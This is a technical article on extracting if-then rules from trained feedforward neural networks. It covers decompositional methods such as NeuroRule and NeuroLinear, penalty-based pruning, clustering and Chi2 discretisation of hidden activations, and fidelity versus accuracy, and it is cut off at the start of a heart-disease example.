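# Extracting rules from a neural network's weights and hidden activations: NeuroLinear, FERNN and related methods

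## What it means to derive rules from inside a network

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into if-then rules that people can read. The networks are classifiers, which take a list of numbers describing an example, such as a patient's test results, and assign the example to a class. What a network has learned is stored in the numerical weights on its connections, and a doctor can learn very little from a table of weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that stays close to the network's predictions.

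Decompositional methods derive a symbolic condition for each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the outputs) and each output unit, then join these conditions into rules that run from the inputs to the classes. Setiono and Liu's *NeuroLinear* (1997) presents a decompositional method whose rules are linear inequalities. FERNN, which Setiono and Leow published in 2000, grows a decision tree over the hidden units.

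### Why people wanted rules

Rule extraction was a way to get readable rules while keeping a network's accuracy. Algorithms that learn decision trees from data produce readable models directly, but Craven pointed out that on some problems networks predicted better than the symbolic methods of the time.

The usual complaint in those years was that neural networks were black boxes. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, likened a trained network to Fermat's note about his last theorem, in which he announced a wonderful discovery but didn't explain it. They also worried that a network is hard to trust on real problems when people can't understand its decisions, and that what it has learned is almost impossible to transfer to another type of system.

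Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, reviews the reasons for extracting rules that he, Robert Andrews and Alan Tickle listed in an influential 1995 survey. The first was to give users an explanation. The second was to gain access to the network's internal states, which they thought mandatory before anyone used networks in air traffic control, power plants or surgery. Rules would also give software engineers something like a decompiled version of the network to compare with its specification, though Diederich grants that this gets them only about halfway to verification. An experienced user who reads the rules may foresee where the network will fail because the training data were sparse. The rules may also reveal a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed.

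These hopes depend on the rules being short. Diederich remarks that extraction methods often produce large rule sets with many conditions per rule, and that such sets explain little or nothing.

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, systematically reviewed 89 papers containing 81 distinct methods. Of these methods, 78 describe the behaviour of a whole network and 3 explain single predictions. The earliest method they found dates from 1988. Many papers followed in the 1990s, then the field declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen. It has revived in recent years along with the general concern for interpretability. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, treats the earlier work as the ideological precursor of what is now called explainable AI.

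The counts cover only English-language papers on supervised feedforward networks and crisp rules, so they leave out a good deal of work on recurrent networks and on fuzzy rules (rules with vague terms such as "high"). The starting date is also debatable. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, likewise traces the field to the late 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems on neural networks and added a routine to explain their inferences. Setiono and Liu had argued that Gallant's system, and a similar one by Saito and Nakano, did not extract rules because they only explained particular outcomes. By that stricter definition, the field began a few years later, with methods such as Fu's KT algorithm of 1991.

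### The network

NeuroLinear and FERNN both work on a feedforward network with one hidden layer. Each example is represented by n input numbers x₁, …, xₙ. A continuous attribute such as blood pressure usually uses one input, while a discrete attribute with several possible values uses one binary input per value.

Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight on its connection, adds the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the unit's weighted sum. The unit then applies a fixed function to the weighted sum, and the number that comes out is its activation. With the hyperbolic tangent as that function, the activation of hidden unit j is

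Hⱼ = tanh(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ), where tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ).

This always lies between −1 and 1. The output units repeat the operation on the hidden activations, with weights v, a bias c (zero where an output unit has none) and the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. For a network with h hidden units, output p is

Sₚ = σ(vₚ₁H₁ + vₚ₂H₂ + … + vₚₕHₕ + cₚ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

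A last convention turns outputs into classes. With two classes, a single output unit is enough, and the input is assigned to class 1 when S exceeds 0.5. With more classes, each class has its own output unit, and the input is assigned to the class with the largest output. An extracted rule describes the network together with this convention.

A trained network is hard to interpret even though these formulas are simple. Craven gives several reasons. A typical network of his day already had hundreds or thousands of weights. The hidden units combine inputs nonlinearly, so the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, and a single weight doesn't show that effect. A hidden unit also may not represent anything a specialist would recognise, because a meaningful feature may correspond to a pattern over many hidden units, and each unit may take part in many such patterns.

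### Kinds of rule

The simplest form is the propositional rule, which tests attributes one at a time, as in "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then class 1". For a continuous attribute, the test is a comparison with a constant, such as "age ≤ 50". If the examples are plotted with one axis per attribute, the boundaries of such a rule are parallel to the axes.

An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik give the example "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A", which replaces four separate rules with three conditions each. The rule is a plain AND when M equals N and a plain OR when M is 1. The form saves a lot of space when N is large. For example, "5 of 10" replaces 252 ordinary rules.

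The conditions of an oblique rule are linear inequalities that combine several attributes, as in "if 0.4 × income − debt < 5, then refuse the loan". The boundary is a slanted line, or a slanted plane in more dimensions. Propositional rules can only approximate it with a staircase, and finer steps require more rules. This is the main reason Setiono and Liu give for preferring oblique rules on continuous data.

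A logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, such as "(x₁ and not x₂) or x₃". A list of propositional rules that all lead to the same class is a DNF formula with one AND for each rule.

On binary inputs, these forms overlap. For example, the oblique condition x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 is equivalent to the M-of-N condition "2 of {x₁, x₂, x₃}" and to the disjunctive normal form "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₃)". This overlap makes it possible to extract rules from weights, because a threshold on a unit's weighted sum is a linear inequality that one can try to rewrite as logic.

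### How much of the network a method uses

In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted extraction methods into three classes by translucency, their term for how much access a method has to the network's internal representation. Most later surveys have kept these classes.

Decompositional methods are at one end of the spectrum. As Diederich describes them, they treat each hidden and output unit in isolation, analyse its weights and bias, and write rules in terms of its inputs. Using such a method therefore requires knowing all the weights, how the units are connected, and which activation function each unit applies.

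Pedagogical methods only need to submit inputs to the network and read the resulting classes, so they work equally well on a support vector machine or any other classifier. A simple version runs the network on a set of examples, replaces their true classes with the network's predictions, and trains an ordinary decision tree on the result. Craven's own algorithm, Trepan, is a pedagogical method that grows a decision tree and queries the network about artificial inputs wherever there are too few training examples.

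Eclectic methods combine both approaches by using information from inside the network to produce rules that go directly from inputs to outputs, with no rules for the hidden units. DEDEC, for example, analyses the weights to rank the inputs by importance, then uses that ranking to choose which inputs the rules should include.

Craven uses "local" for methods that extract rules unit by unit and "global" for the rest, whereas the 2023 review uses "local" for methods that explain a single prediction. NeuroLinear and FERNN are global, decompositional methods in the review's sense. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also class both as intrinsic, meaning that they simplify the network to make extraction easier.

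Craven held that unit-by-unit methods usually need less computation than searches over the whole network, but work on fewer types of network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that a unit with n binary inputs may have as many as 2ⁿ input combinations to examine. Both statements are right, because the computation a decompositional method needs depends mainly on how many connections enter each unit. Ten binary inputs give 1,024 possible combinations, and 30 give more than a billion.

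### Two sets of rules and a substitution

In the decompositional scheme for a network with one hidden layer, Setiono and Liu first discretise each hidden unit's continuous activations into a few intervals. They then derive rules that give the class in terms of these intervals, followed by a condition on the inputs for each interval. Substituting these conditions into the rules gives the class directly in terms of the inputs.

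Craven illustrates the substitution with a network that has three hidden units. The output is on when h₁, h₂ or h₃ is on. Unit h₁ is on when x₁ and x₂ are true, h₂ when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and h₃ when x₅ is true. Replacing each hidden unit with its condition gives the rule that the output is on when "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or x₅" holds.

A small network with actual weights shows where such conditions come from. Let there be three binary inputs, two tanh hidden units and one sigmoid output:

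H₁ = tanh(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3)

H₂ = tanh(2x₁ − 2x₃ − 1)

S = σ(4H₁ − 4H₂ − 4)

Three binary inputs allow eight different examples, so the whole behaviour of the network fits in a table.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | H₁ | H₂ | S | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.995 | −0.762 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.762 | −0.995 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.762 | −0.762 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.762 | −0.995 | 0.954 | 1 |
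| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.762 | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.762 | −0.762 | 0.890 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | −0.762 | 0.954 | 1 |

The activations of both hidden units leave a wide gap around zero, so zero is a natural threshold between "high" and "low" activations. All four combinations of high and low occur in the table, and only one of them goes with class 1. The first set of rules therefore assigns class 1 if H₁ is high and H₂ is low, and class 0 otherwise.

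The second step needs a condition on the inputs for "H₁ is high" and another for "H₂ is low". The hyperbolic tangent is increasing and equals zero at zero, so an activation is positive exactly when the weighted sum is positive. H₁ is high when 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ > 3, which on binary inputs means at least two of the three are 1. H₂ is low when 2x₁ − 2x₃ < 1. This fails only when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so the condition is equivalent to "not x₁, or x₃".

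Now the substitution. Class 1 requires both conditions together:

[(x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₃)] and [(not x₁) or x₃]

Multiplying out gives six ANDs, one for each way of choosing a term from the first bracket and a term from the second. Two of them demand both x₁ and not x₁, and no input can satisfy them. Of the four that remain, "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" is a special case of "x₁ and x₃", while "not x₁ and x₂ and x₃" is a special case of "x₂ and x₃". Two rules are left:

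- If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1, then class 1.
- If x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, then class 1.

Every other input belongs to class 0, and the rules match all eight rows of the table. The merged rules also show that the network outputs class 1 only when x₃ is 1, which neither hidden unit's condition shows by itself.

With eight possible inputs, the table would have worked just as well. Twenty binary inputs would need a table of more than a million rows, and continuous inputs have no complete table, so reasoning from the weights is more useful in those cases. But the multiplication in the merger can produce a very large number of terms. If a rule mentions five hidden units and the condition for each one has ten terms, multiplying out produces 100,000 ANDs before any simplification. El Mekkaoui and colleagues write that the literature has tended to neglect the removal of redundant rules, which they consider most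 pressing for decompositional methods and large networks.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Two different questions arise about a finished set of rules: whether it agrees with the network, and whether it is right. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the rules give the correct class. Zhou writes them side by side. For a test set X, with f_R for the rules, f_N for the network and h for the true classification,

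fidelity = 1 − Prob{x in X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{x in X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Fidelity and accuracy are equal when the network makes no mistakes on X. Suppose the network above was meant to learn a majority vote, so that the true class is 1 whenever at least two inputs are 1. The network then misclassifies one input, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, as class 0. If the eight inputs are the test set, the two extracted rules have a fidelity of 100% but an accuracy of 87.5%, because they reproduce this mistake. The single rule "if 2 of {x₁, x₂, x₃}, then class 1" has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 87.5%.

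Zhou argues that this conflict is unavoidable wherever the network errs, because the rules can match either the network's output or the correct answer, but not both. This is fairly common in practice, and he cites several groups whose extracted rules did better on new examples than the networks they came from.

Towell and Shavlik observe that rules can also disagree with the network because they tend to omit connections with small weights, whose effects add up in the network. The rules then fire on some inputs where they should not and fail to fire on others where they should. Towell and Shavlik see no way to limit which kinds of disagreement occur, short of copying each unit with all its connections.

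The choice of measure depends on what the rules are for. Zhou advises judging them by accuracy and ignoring fidelity if the aim is a readable classifier that will replace the network, and by fidelity, ignoring accuracy, if the aim is to understand the network. Bewley agrees that there is no coherent compromise between the two. This seems right, at least for someone who intends to keep using the network. An engineer who read only the majority rule in the example above would have a perfect description of the task but would not learn that the network fails on one of its eight inputs.

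## Training and pruning the network so that few connections remain

In the small example network above, each hidden unit had at most three inputs, so a reader could turn its weighted sum into logic by hand. But after ordinary training, every input is usually connected to every hidden unit, and hardly any weight is exactly zero.

A unit with many incoming weights has unreadable rules even when most of the weights are small. Suppose a hidden unit has twelve binary inputs and is "high" when their weighted sum exceeds 4. The weights on x₁ and x₂ are 3, and the other ten are 0.2. The unit is high when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It is also high when only one of them is 1 and at least six of the ten weak inputs are 1, because 3 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.2. There are 210 ways to choose six inputs out of ten, so the condition in disjunctive normal form has 1 + 210 + 210 = 421 conjunctions. Without the ten weak connections,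 it has only one, "x₁ and x₂". With continuous inputs, the condition is a linear inequality instead of a list of combinations, but an inequality with a dozen terms isn't much easier to understand.

Pruning removes the weak connections while keeping the network's accuracy. It is useful for more than rule extraction, since the smallest network that fits the data tends to do best on new examples, a rule of thumb Reed and Marks (1999) give in *Pruning Algorithms*. They note that finding this network by training networks of many sizes can take a long time. For *NeuroRule*, an earlier system for binary inputs, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) considered building a network up from a minimal size. They chose to start with too many hidden units and prune because they wanted few inputs as well as few hidden units.

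### An error function that charges for weights

Training adjusts the weights to make an error function as small as possible. NeuroRule and NeuroLinear both use the cross-entropy. Let tᵢₚ be the target for example i at output unit p (1 if the example belongs to that unit's class, otherwise 0), and let Sᵢₚ be the network's actual output. The error is

E = −Σᵢ Σₚ [tᵢₚ log Sᵢₚ + (1 − tᵢₚ) log(1 − Sᵢₚ)].

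When the target is 1, an output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the error, an output of 0.5 adds 0.69, and an output of 0.1 adds 2.30. Lu and colleagues preferred this error function to the more common sum of squared errors because training converges faster with it.

The cross-entropy alone gives a useless weight little reason to shrink. If an input has no bearing on the class, its weight may stay somewhere near the random value it started from. Setiono's remedy is to add a penalty that depends only on the weights:

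P = ε₁ Σ βw²/(1 + βw²) + ε₂ Σ w²

Both sums run over all the network's weights, from inputs to hidden units and from hidden units to outputs. The constants ε₁, ε₂ and β are positive, and training minimises E + P. Setiono (1997), in *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks*, explains that the first part of P discourages unnecessary connections and the second stops weights from growing too large.

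The table shows how this works with ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.001 and β = 10. The "charge" is what a single weight adds to the penalty, and the "pull" is the slope of that charge, which measures how strongly training pushes the weight towards zero.

| Weight | βw²/(1 + βw²) | Charge, first part | Pull, first part | Charge, second part | Pull, second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.165 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
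| 1 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0007 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

The first part of the penalty is roughly the same for any connection whose weight is not close to zero. It is scarcely larger for a weight of 3 than for a weight of 1, so it does almost nothing to shrink large weights. Its effect on a weight of 0.1 is more than 200 times as strong as on a weight of 3. A small weight therefore shrinks towards zero unless the connection helps to classify the examples, in which case the cross-entropy term counteracts the penalty.

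By contrast, the second part's pull grows in proportion to the weight, and with these constants it exceeds the first part's pull once the weight passes about 1.75. The second part matters because the test for removing a connection, described below, depends on the size of the weights.

A penalty on squared weights alone would be a poor guide to pruning. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and a hidden unit needs a total weight of 2 from them. The sum of squares is 2 if the inputs share the weight equally and 4 if one carries it all, so this penalty keeps both connections. The full penalty is 0.184 if they share the weight and 0.102 if one carries it all, so one connection can be removed. The data don't determine which one remains. That may depend on the random starting weights, and a reader of the rules could wrongly conclude that the missing input is unrelated to the class.

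### The prune-and-retrain loop

The penalty shrinks weights but does not make them exactly zero, because its effect weakens as a weight approaches zero. Choosing which connections to delete therefore requires a separate step.

Let w be the weight from an input to a hidden unit, and vₚ the weight from that hidden unit to output p. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, so deleting the connection with weight w changes the hidden unit's weighted sum by at most |w|. The hidden unit applies the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope never exceeds 1, so its activation also changes by at most |w|, and the weighted sum at output p changes by at most |vₚw|. The output unit applies the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, so the output changes by at most |vₚw|/4.

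Suppose that, after training, every output for a correctly classified example is within η₁ of its target. If |vₚw| ≤ 4η₂ for every output, deleting the connection shifts no output by more than η₂. As long as η₁ + η₂ is below 0.5, each output stays on the correct side of 0.5 and the example keeps its class. A connection from a hidden unit to an output can likewise be deleted when |vₚ| ≤ 4η₂, because the unit's activation lies between −1 and 1.

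With η₂ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.4. A weight of 0.3 into a hidden unit whose only outgoing weight is 1 can be removed, since the product is 0.3. The same weight into a unit with an outgoing weight of 5 has to stay, since the product is 1.5. Simpler methods delete the smallest weights, which is not always the best choice, according to *DANNP*, a paper on a pruning tool.

The loop in NeuroRule runs as follows:

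1. Train the fully connected network with the penalty until it reaches the required accuracy and its correct outputs lie within η₁ of their targets.
2. Delete every connection that passes the relevant test.
3. If no connection passes, delete the input connection for which the largest |vₚw| is smallest.
4. Retrain the remaining weights. If accuracy has fallen below an acceptable level, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

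The guarantee from the inequalities covers only training examples and only one deletion at a time. Step 2 may delete dozens of connections, whose effects add up. Step 3 deletes a connection that has failed the test, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. In practice, retraining recovers the lost accuracy, and the accuracy check determines when pruning stops.

### What the loop leaves

Lu and colleagues demonstrate the training and pruning loop on artificial records of people with nine attributes, including salary, commission, age, zip code and loan size. The correct class depended only on age and salary. For instance, people under 40 belonged to Group A if they earned between 50,000 and 100,000. They generated 1,000 training examples, added 5% noise, and divided the numeric attributes into intervals, which gave 86 binary inputs plus one constant input for the bias. They report 386 connections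 for a network with four hidden units and two outputs, but 87 × 4 + 4 × 2 is 356.

Pruning continued as long as accuracy on the training set stayed above 90%. It left 17 connections, three hidden units and seven inputs. The hidden units had four, two and five inputs, so there were at most 16 + 4 + 32 = 52 input patterns to examine. A single unit connected to all 86 inputs would have had about 8 × 10²⁵ patterns. The pruned network correctly classified 96.3% of the training examples and all 1,000 test examples.

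The seven surviving inputs all came from salary, commission and age. Of the attributes with no bearing on the class, the loop had discarded six and kept only commission. Commission survived because it can stand in for salary, since people in these data earn a commission only if their salary is below 75,000. The rules that Lu and colleagues extracted mention commission repeatedly. Given its link to salary, the rules are equivalent to the formula that generated the classes, but they would suggest to a reader unaware of the link that commission matters in its own right.

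On harder problems, the accuracy limit at which pruning stopped largely determined the network's final accuracy. Lu and colleagues pruned networks for eight classification functions, and on five of them training accuracy ended between 90.1% and 91.9%, just above the 90% limit. On the test examples for those five, the pruned networks were 3.2 percentage points more accurate than the decision-tree program C4.5 on one function and 0.8 to 2.2 points less accurate on the other four. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the networks were more accurate before pruning. A higher limit would have kept more of that accuracy but produced longer rules, and they treat the balance between the two as a design decision. For NeuroLinear's heart-disease example, Setiono and Liu set the limit at 85% and ended with ten connections.

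In the penalty-function paper, Setiono tested the method on well-known artificial problems whose answers follow a fixed rule. In the contiguity problem, the network must count the unbroken runs of 1s in a string. In the parity problems it must determine whether the number of 1s is odd, and in the three monks problems it must classify imaginary robots by their features. For many of these problems, the pruned networks had fewer connections than any previously reported. Parity is a useful test because flipping any input changes the answer, so a pruning method can remove connections and hidden units but can't discard an input without causing mistakes.

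Goh and Abidi (1999), in *Re-visiting Backpropagation Network Optimization*, independently applied Setiono's penalty and deletion tests to two small public data sets, with 24 and 625 examples. In the best cases, they removed up to half of the connections and kept high accuracy. NeuroRule had removed about 95%, but that was a favourable case because most of the attributes in its data were irrelevant by design.

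Goh and Abidi also varied the strength of the penalty. A larger ε₁ led to more pruning only up to a point, and above 0.02 their networks failed to train within about a million cycles. This limit probably depends on the data and the training method. They used ordinary backpropagation, which follows the slope of the error downhill, while Lu and colleagues used a faster quasi-Newton method. The choice of error function mattered more. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, no network trained successfully on the larger data set once they added any penalty.

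They also found that pruning removed more connections from networks with sigmoid hidden units than from networks with the hyperbolic tangent units that Setiono used. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so deleting an input connection changes the output less, and the threshold for |vₚw| rises from 4η₂ to 16η₂. In practice, the gain was much less than fourfold.

### Splitting a hidden unit that still has too many inputs

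Sometimes a hidden unit keeps many inputs no matter how long the pruning loop runs. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trains a second, smaller network to describe such a unit.

The procedure begins after the method has replaced the hidden unit's continuous activations with a few discrete values. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs and three discrete values. Setiono's method builds a subnetwork with the same 20 inputs, a new hidden layer and three output units, one for each value. The subnetwork uses the original training examples, but its target is the hidden unit's discrete value, encoded as (1, 0, 0) for the first value, (0, 1, 0) for the second and (0, 0, 1) for the third. The method trains and prunes the subnetwork as it did the original network, then extracts rules that state when the original unit takes each value. If a hidden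 unit in the subnetwork also has too many inputs, the method splits that unit in the same way. It stops when every unit has few inputs or, in NeuroRule's version, when another subnetwork would no longer simplify anything.

Setiono applied the method to problems from molecular biology and signal processing and reported reasonably compact rules with high accuracy. Lu and colleagues rarely needed the method, and the exception they mention is a genetics problem with 60 attributes.

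Splitting a unit makes the rules depend less directly on the weights. The subnetwork learns from the unit's inputs and discrete values on the training examples, without using the unit's own weights, much as a pedagogical method learns from a whole network. Its output may therefore differ from the unit's on other inputs. Each further split adds another trained approximation that may introduce errors.

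### The cost of the loop, and which network the rules describe

Every pass through the pruning loop retrains the network, so deleting one connection per pass would have taken well over 300 rounds of training in NeuroRule's example. The deletion tests usually allow many connections to be removed at once, which reduces the number of rounds. Goh and Abidi's runs took between a few seconds and several minutes on 1999 desktop computers, though each network had fewer than a hundred connections. FERNN saves time by removing connections without retraining.

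A more serious drawback is that the rules describe the pruned network, which may behave differently from the original. In the twelve-input unit at the start of this section, deleting the ten weak connections changes the unit's state on 772 of the 4,096 possible inputs (19%). If the training examples seldom include those inputs, training accuracy barely changes and pruning continues. Even two networks with the same accuracy can disagree. If each is right on 90% of the examples but they misclassify different ones, they can disagree on as many as 20%.

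The changes that pruning makes to a network are harmless if the rules will replace it, as Lu and colleagues intended when they extracted rules for searching large databases. But a network already in use may have been trained without a penalty, and retraining it with one changes it even before any connections are removed. The rules can then match the pruned network perfectly and still misdescribe the one in use.

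Rules extracted from a pruned lending network could easily mislead an auditor who asked whether the original network used applicants' zip codes. In NeuroRule's example, the nine zip-code inputs had 36 connections to the hidden units before pruning and none afterwards. The extracted rules don't mention zip codes, but the original network may have used them.

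## Grouping hidden activations into a few intervals

Pruning leaves each hidden unit with few inputs, but the unit's activation can still be any number between −1 and 1. If the inputs are continuous, a thousand training examples usually produce about a thousand different activations in each unit. A separate rule for every combination of activations would just reproduce the training examples and would not cover new inputs. In the small example network, the activations had a wide gap around zero, so it was easy to choose a threshold between "high" and "low". Other networks may have no obvious gap, so an extraction method needs a procedure for finding thresholds.

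Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, presented an early algorithm that extracts rules comparable to those of decision trees. It is based on the observation that a few discrete values can usually replace a hidden unit's continuous activations without making the network inaccurate.

A short calculation shows why a few intervals may be enough. With a single output unit, the class depends only on whether the output's weighted sum z = v₁H₁ + … + vₕHₕ + c is above or below zero. If a method replaces each activation Hⱼ with a number at most dⱼ away, z changes by at most |v₁|d₁ + … + |vₕ|dₕ, so the class stays the same if z was further from zero than that. In the example network, the outgoing weights are 4 and −4 and z is never closer to zero than 2.1, so both activations can shift by 0.26 without changing any class. The hyperbolic tangent also helps because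 it maps all weighted sums above 2 to activations between 0.96 and 1.

### Clustering by distance in NeuroRule

NeuroRule groups the activations of one hidden unit at a time. The user picks a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and the algorithm goes through the training examples in order:

1. The first example's activation becomes the centre of the first cluster.
2. For each later example, the algorithm finds the nearest centre. If the activation lies within ε of it, the example joins that cluster. Otherwise its activation becomes the centre of a new cluster.
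3. After the last example, the average activation of each cluster's members replaces its centre.
4. The algorithm runs the network again with every activation replaced by its cluster's average, and measures the accuracy.
5. If the accuracy is below the required level, the algorithm reduces ε and starts again.

With ε = 0.6, this procedure finds two clusters for each unit in the example network. The cluster averages are −0.82 and 0.82 for H₁, and −0.84 and 0.76 for H₂. When these four averages replace the original activations, the network still classifies all eight inputs as it did before.

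The tolerance ε limits the number of clusters per hidden unit. The cluster centres lie more than ε apart on a range of length 2, so a unit can have at most four clusters when ε = 0.6 and at most 20 when ε = 0.1. Reducing ε eventually gives every distinct activation its own cluster, which restores the network's original accuracy. The loop therefore always ends, but it may produce far too many clusters for the rules to be readable.

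The clusters also depend on the order of the examples. Suppose three activations are 0, 0.5 and 1, with ε = 0.6. If 0 comes first, 0.5 joins its cluster and 1 starts another. If 0.5 comes first, all three end up in one cluster. The accuracy check rules out many harmful groupings, but it is based only on the number of correct answers, so a grouping can pass it and still change the predicted class of some examples.

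Lu and colleagues work through the salary-and-age problem from the previous section, where pruning left three hidden units. With ε = 0.6, the 1,000 training examples formed three clusters in the first unit, two in the second and three in the third. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and they computed the network's output for each. Only five of these combinations lead to Group A:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output for Group A |
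|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

For the other 13 combinations, the output for Group A is at most 0.18. The first three rows differ only in unit 1, so one rule covers them: if unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is −1, the class is Group A. The last two rows need a rule each, and all other combinations are assigned to Group B.

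These three rules use only five different cluster values, and nine short rules give the binary inputs that produce them. Substituting the nine into the three yields 14 conjunctions. Ten of these are either impossible, such as one that requires a person to be both under 40 and at least 60, or special cases of others. Four rules remain, plus the default of Group B. On the same problem, C4.5rules, a program that turns C4.5's decision trees into rules, produced 18 rules.

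### Merging intervals with Chi2

NeuroRule clusters activations by distance alone and does not use their classes until the accuracy check. It may therefore put neighbouring activations from different classes into one cluster, or split a long run of activations from the same class. NeuroLinear instead uses the Chi2 algorithm, which takes the classes into account from the start.

Chi2 was originally a tool for preparing raw data. It builds on ChiMerge (Kerber, 1992), which uses the chi-square statistic to turn numeric attributes into discrete ones. ChiMerge requires the user to choose a significance level, and Liu and Setiono (1997) point out in *Feature Selection via Discretization* that a poor choice gives too many or too few intervals. They designed Chi2 to find the level from the data. To apply Chi2 to a network, Setiono and Liu treat each hidden unit as an attribute and its activations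 as the attribute's values.

The algorithm starts with as many intervals as there are distinct activations and merges them step by step:

1. Sort each unit's activations and give every distinct value its own interval.
2. Take one unit and compute the chi-square statistic for every pair of adjoining intervals.
3. Find the pair with the lowest statistic. If it is below the current critical value and merging the pair creates no conflict, merge the two intervals and return to step 2.
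4. If merging that pair would create a conflict, mark the unit as finished.
5. Go on to the next unfinished unit. After a full round, raise the critical value and begin another round, until every unit is finished.

A conflict occurs when two examples from different classes fall into the same interval on every hidden unit, so no rule based on the intervals can separate them.

The statistic measures how much the mix of classes differs between two adjoining intervals. Let Aᵢⱼ be the number of examples of class j in interval i, Rᵢ the total for interval i, Cⱼ the total for class j over both intervals, and N the total number of examples in the two. If the intervals had the same mix of classes, one would expect Eᵢⱼ = RᵢCⱼ/N examples in each position. The statistic adds up the squared differences from these expected counts:

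χ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)² / Eᵢⱼ

Suppose the lower interval holds 8 examples of class 1 and 2 of class 2, while the upper holds 3 and 7.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower interval | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Upper interval | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The expected counts are 10 × 11/20 = 5.5 for class 1 and 10 × 9/20 = 4.5 for class 2 in each interval. Every actual count is 2.5 away from its expected value, so

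χ² = 2 × (2.5²/5.5) + 2 × (2.5²/4.5) = 2.27 + 2.78 = 5.05.

With two classes, the critical value at the 5% significance level is 3.84. If two intervals had the same underlying mix of classes, their statistic would exceed this value by chance only about one time in twenty. The statistic here is 5.05, so the intervals stay separate at this level. If the upper interval held 7 and 3 examples instead, the statistic would be 0.27. Chi2 could then merge the pair immediately, because it normally starts at the 50% level, where the critical value is 0.455.

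The early rounds mostly join neighbouring activations that belong to the same class. Setiono and Liu replace an expected count of zero with 0.05, so the statistic is 0.1 when two adjoining intervals contain only examples of the same class. When each interval contains a single, different class, the statistic equals the total number of examples in the two intervals, so it is 2 for two single examples and 20 for two groups of ten. Chi2 therefore tests a boundary around one stray example for removal long before it tests one between two large groups.

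Raising the critical value makes merging easier. At the 1% level it is 6.63, so the intervals in the worked example would then qualify for merging. In effect, the chi-square statistic determines the order of the merges and the no-conflict condition when they stop, so the starting level hardly affects the result. Liu and Setiono found that the final levels are the same unless the starting level is too small, such as 0.05.

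If a hidden unit ends up with a single interval, the rules don't need that unit. Liu and Setiono tested Chi2 on 600 artificial records whose class depended only on whether one attribute was below 25, between 25 and 50, or above 50. Chi2 found three intervals for that attribute and reduced two others to a single interval each. One of these was irrelevant, and the other was redundant because it was always three times the first attribute. A hidden unit that duplicates another could disappear from the rules in the same way.

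The strict no-conflict condition can leave more intervals than necessary. NeuroLinear stops merging a unit's intervals as soon as merging the lowest-scoring pair would create a conflict, even if other pairs could merge without one. A few unusual examples can therefore stop the process early. Liu and Setiono's journal version of Chi2 allows some conflicts. In each group of examples with identical intervals, it counts those outside the group's most common class, then divides the sum of these counts by the total number of examples. Merging continues while this inconsistency rate stays within a limit set by the user. The default limit is zero, but Liu and Setiono used 5% for the Iris data set.

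For the rules to describe the network, the class labels in this procedure should be the network's own predictions. Setiono and Liu's heart-disease example is consistent with this, since the rules and the pruned network have the same training accuracy, 86.14%. Rules that separated the true classes without conflicts would have classified every training example correctly.

### Making rules from the discretised table

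After grouping, each training example is a short list of interval numbers with a class label. The 18 combinations in NeuroRule's example were few enough to check by hand. For larger tables, NeuroLinear uses X2R, which Liu and Tan (1995) introduced as a fast rule generator for numeric and discrete data.

In the heart-disease network, Chi2 left two intervals for the first hidden unit and three for the second. X2R's rules assign the six combinations as follows, where "positive" means that the patient has heart disease:

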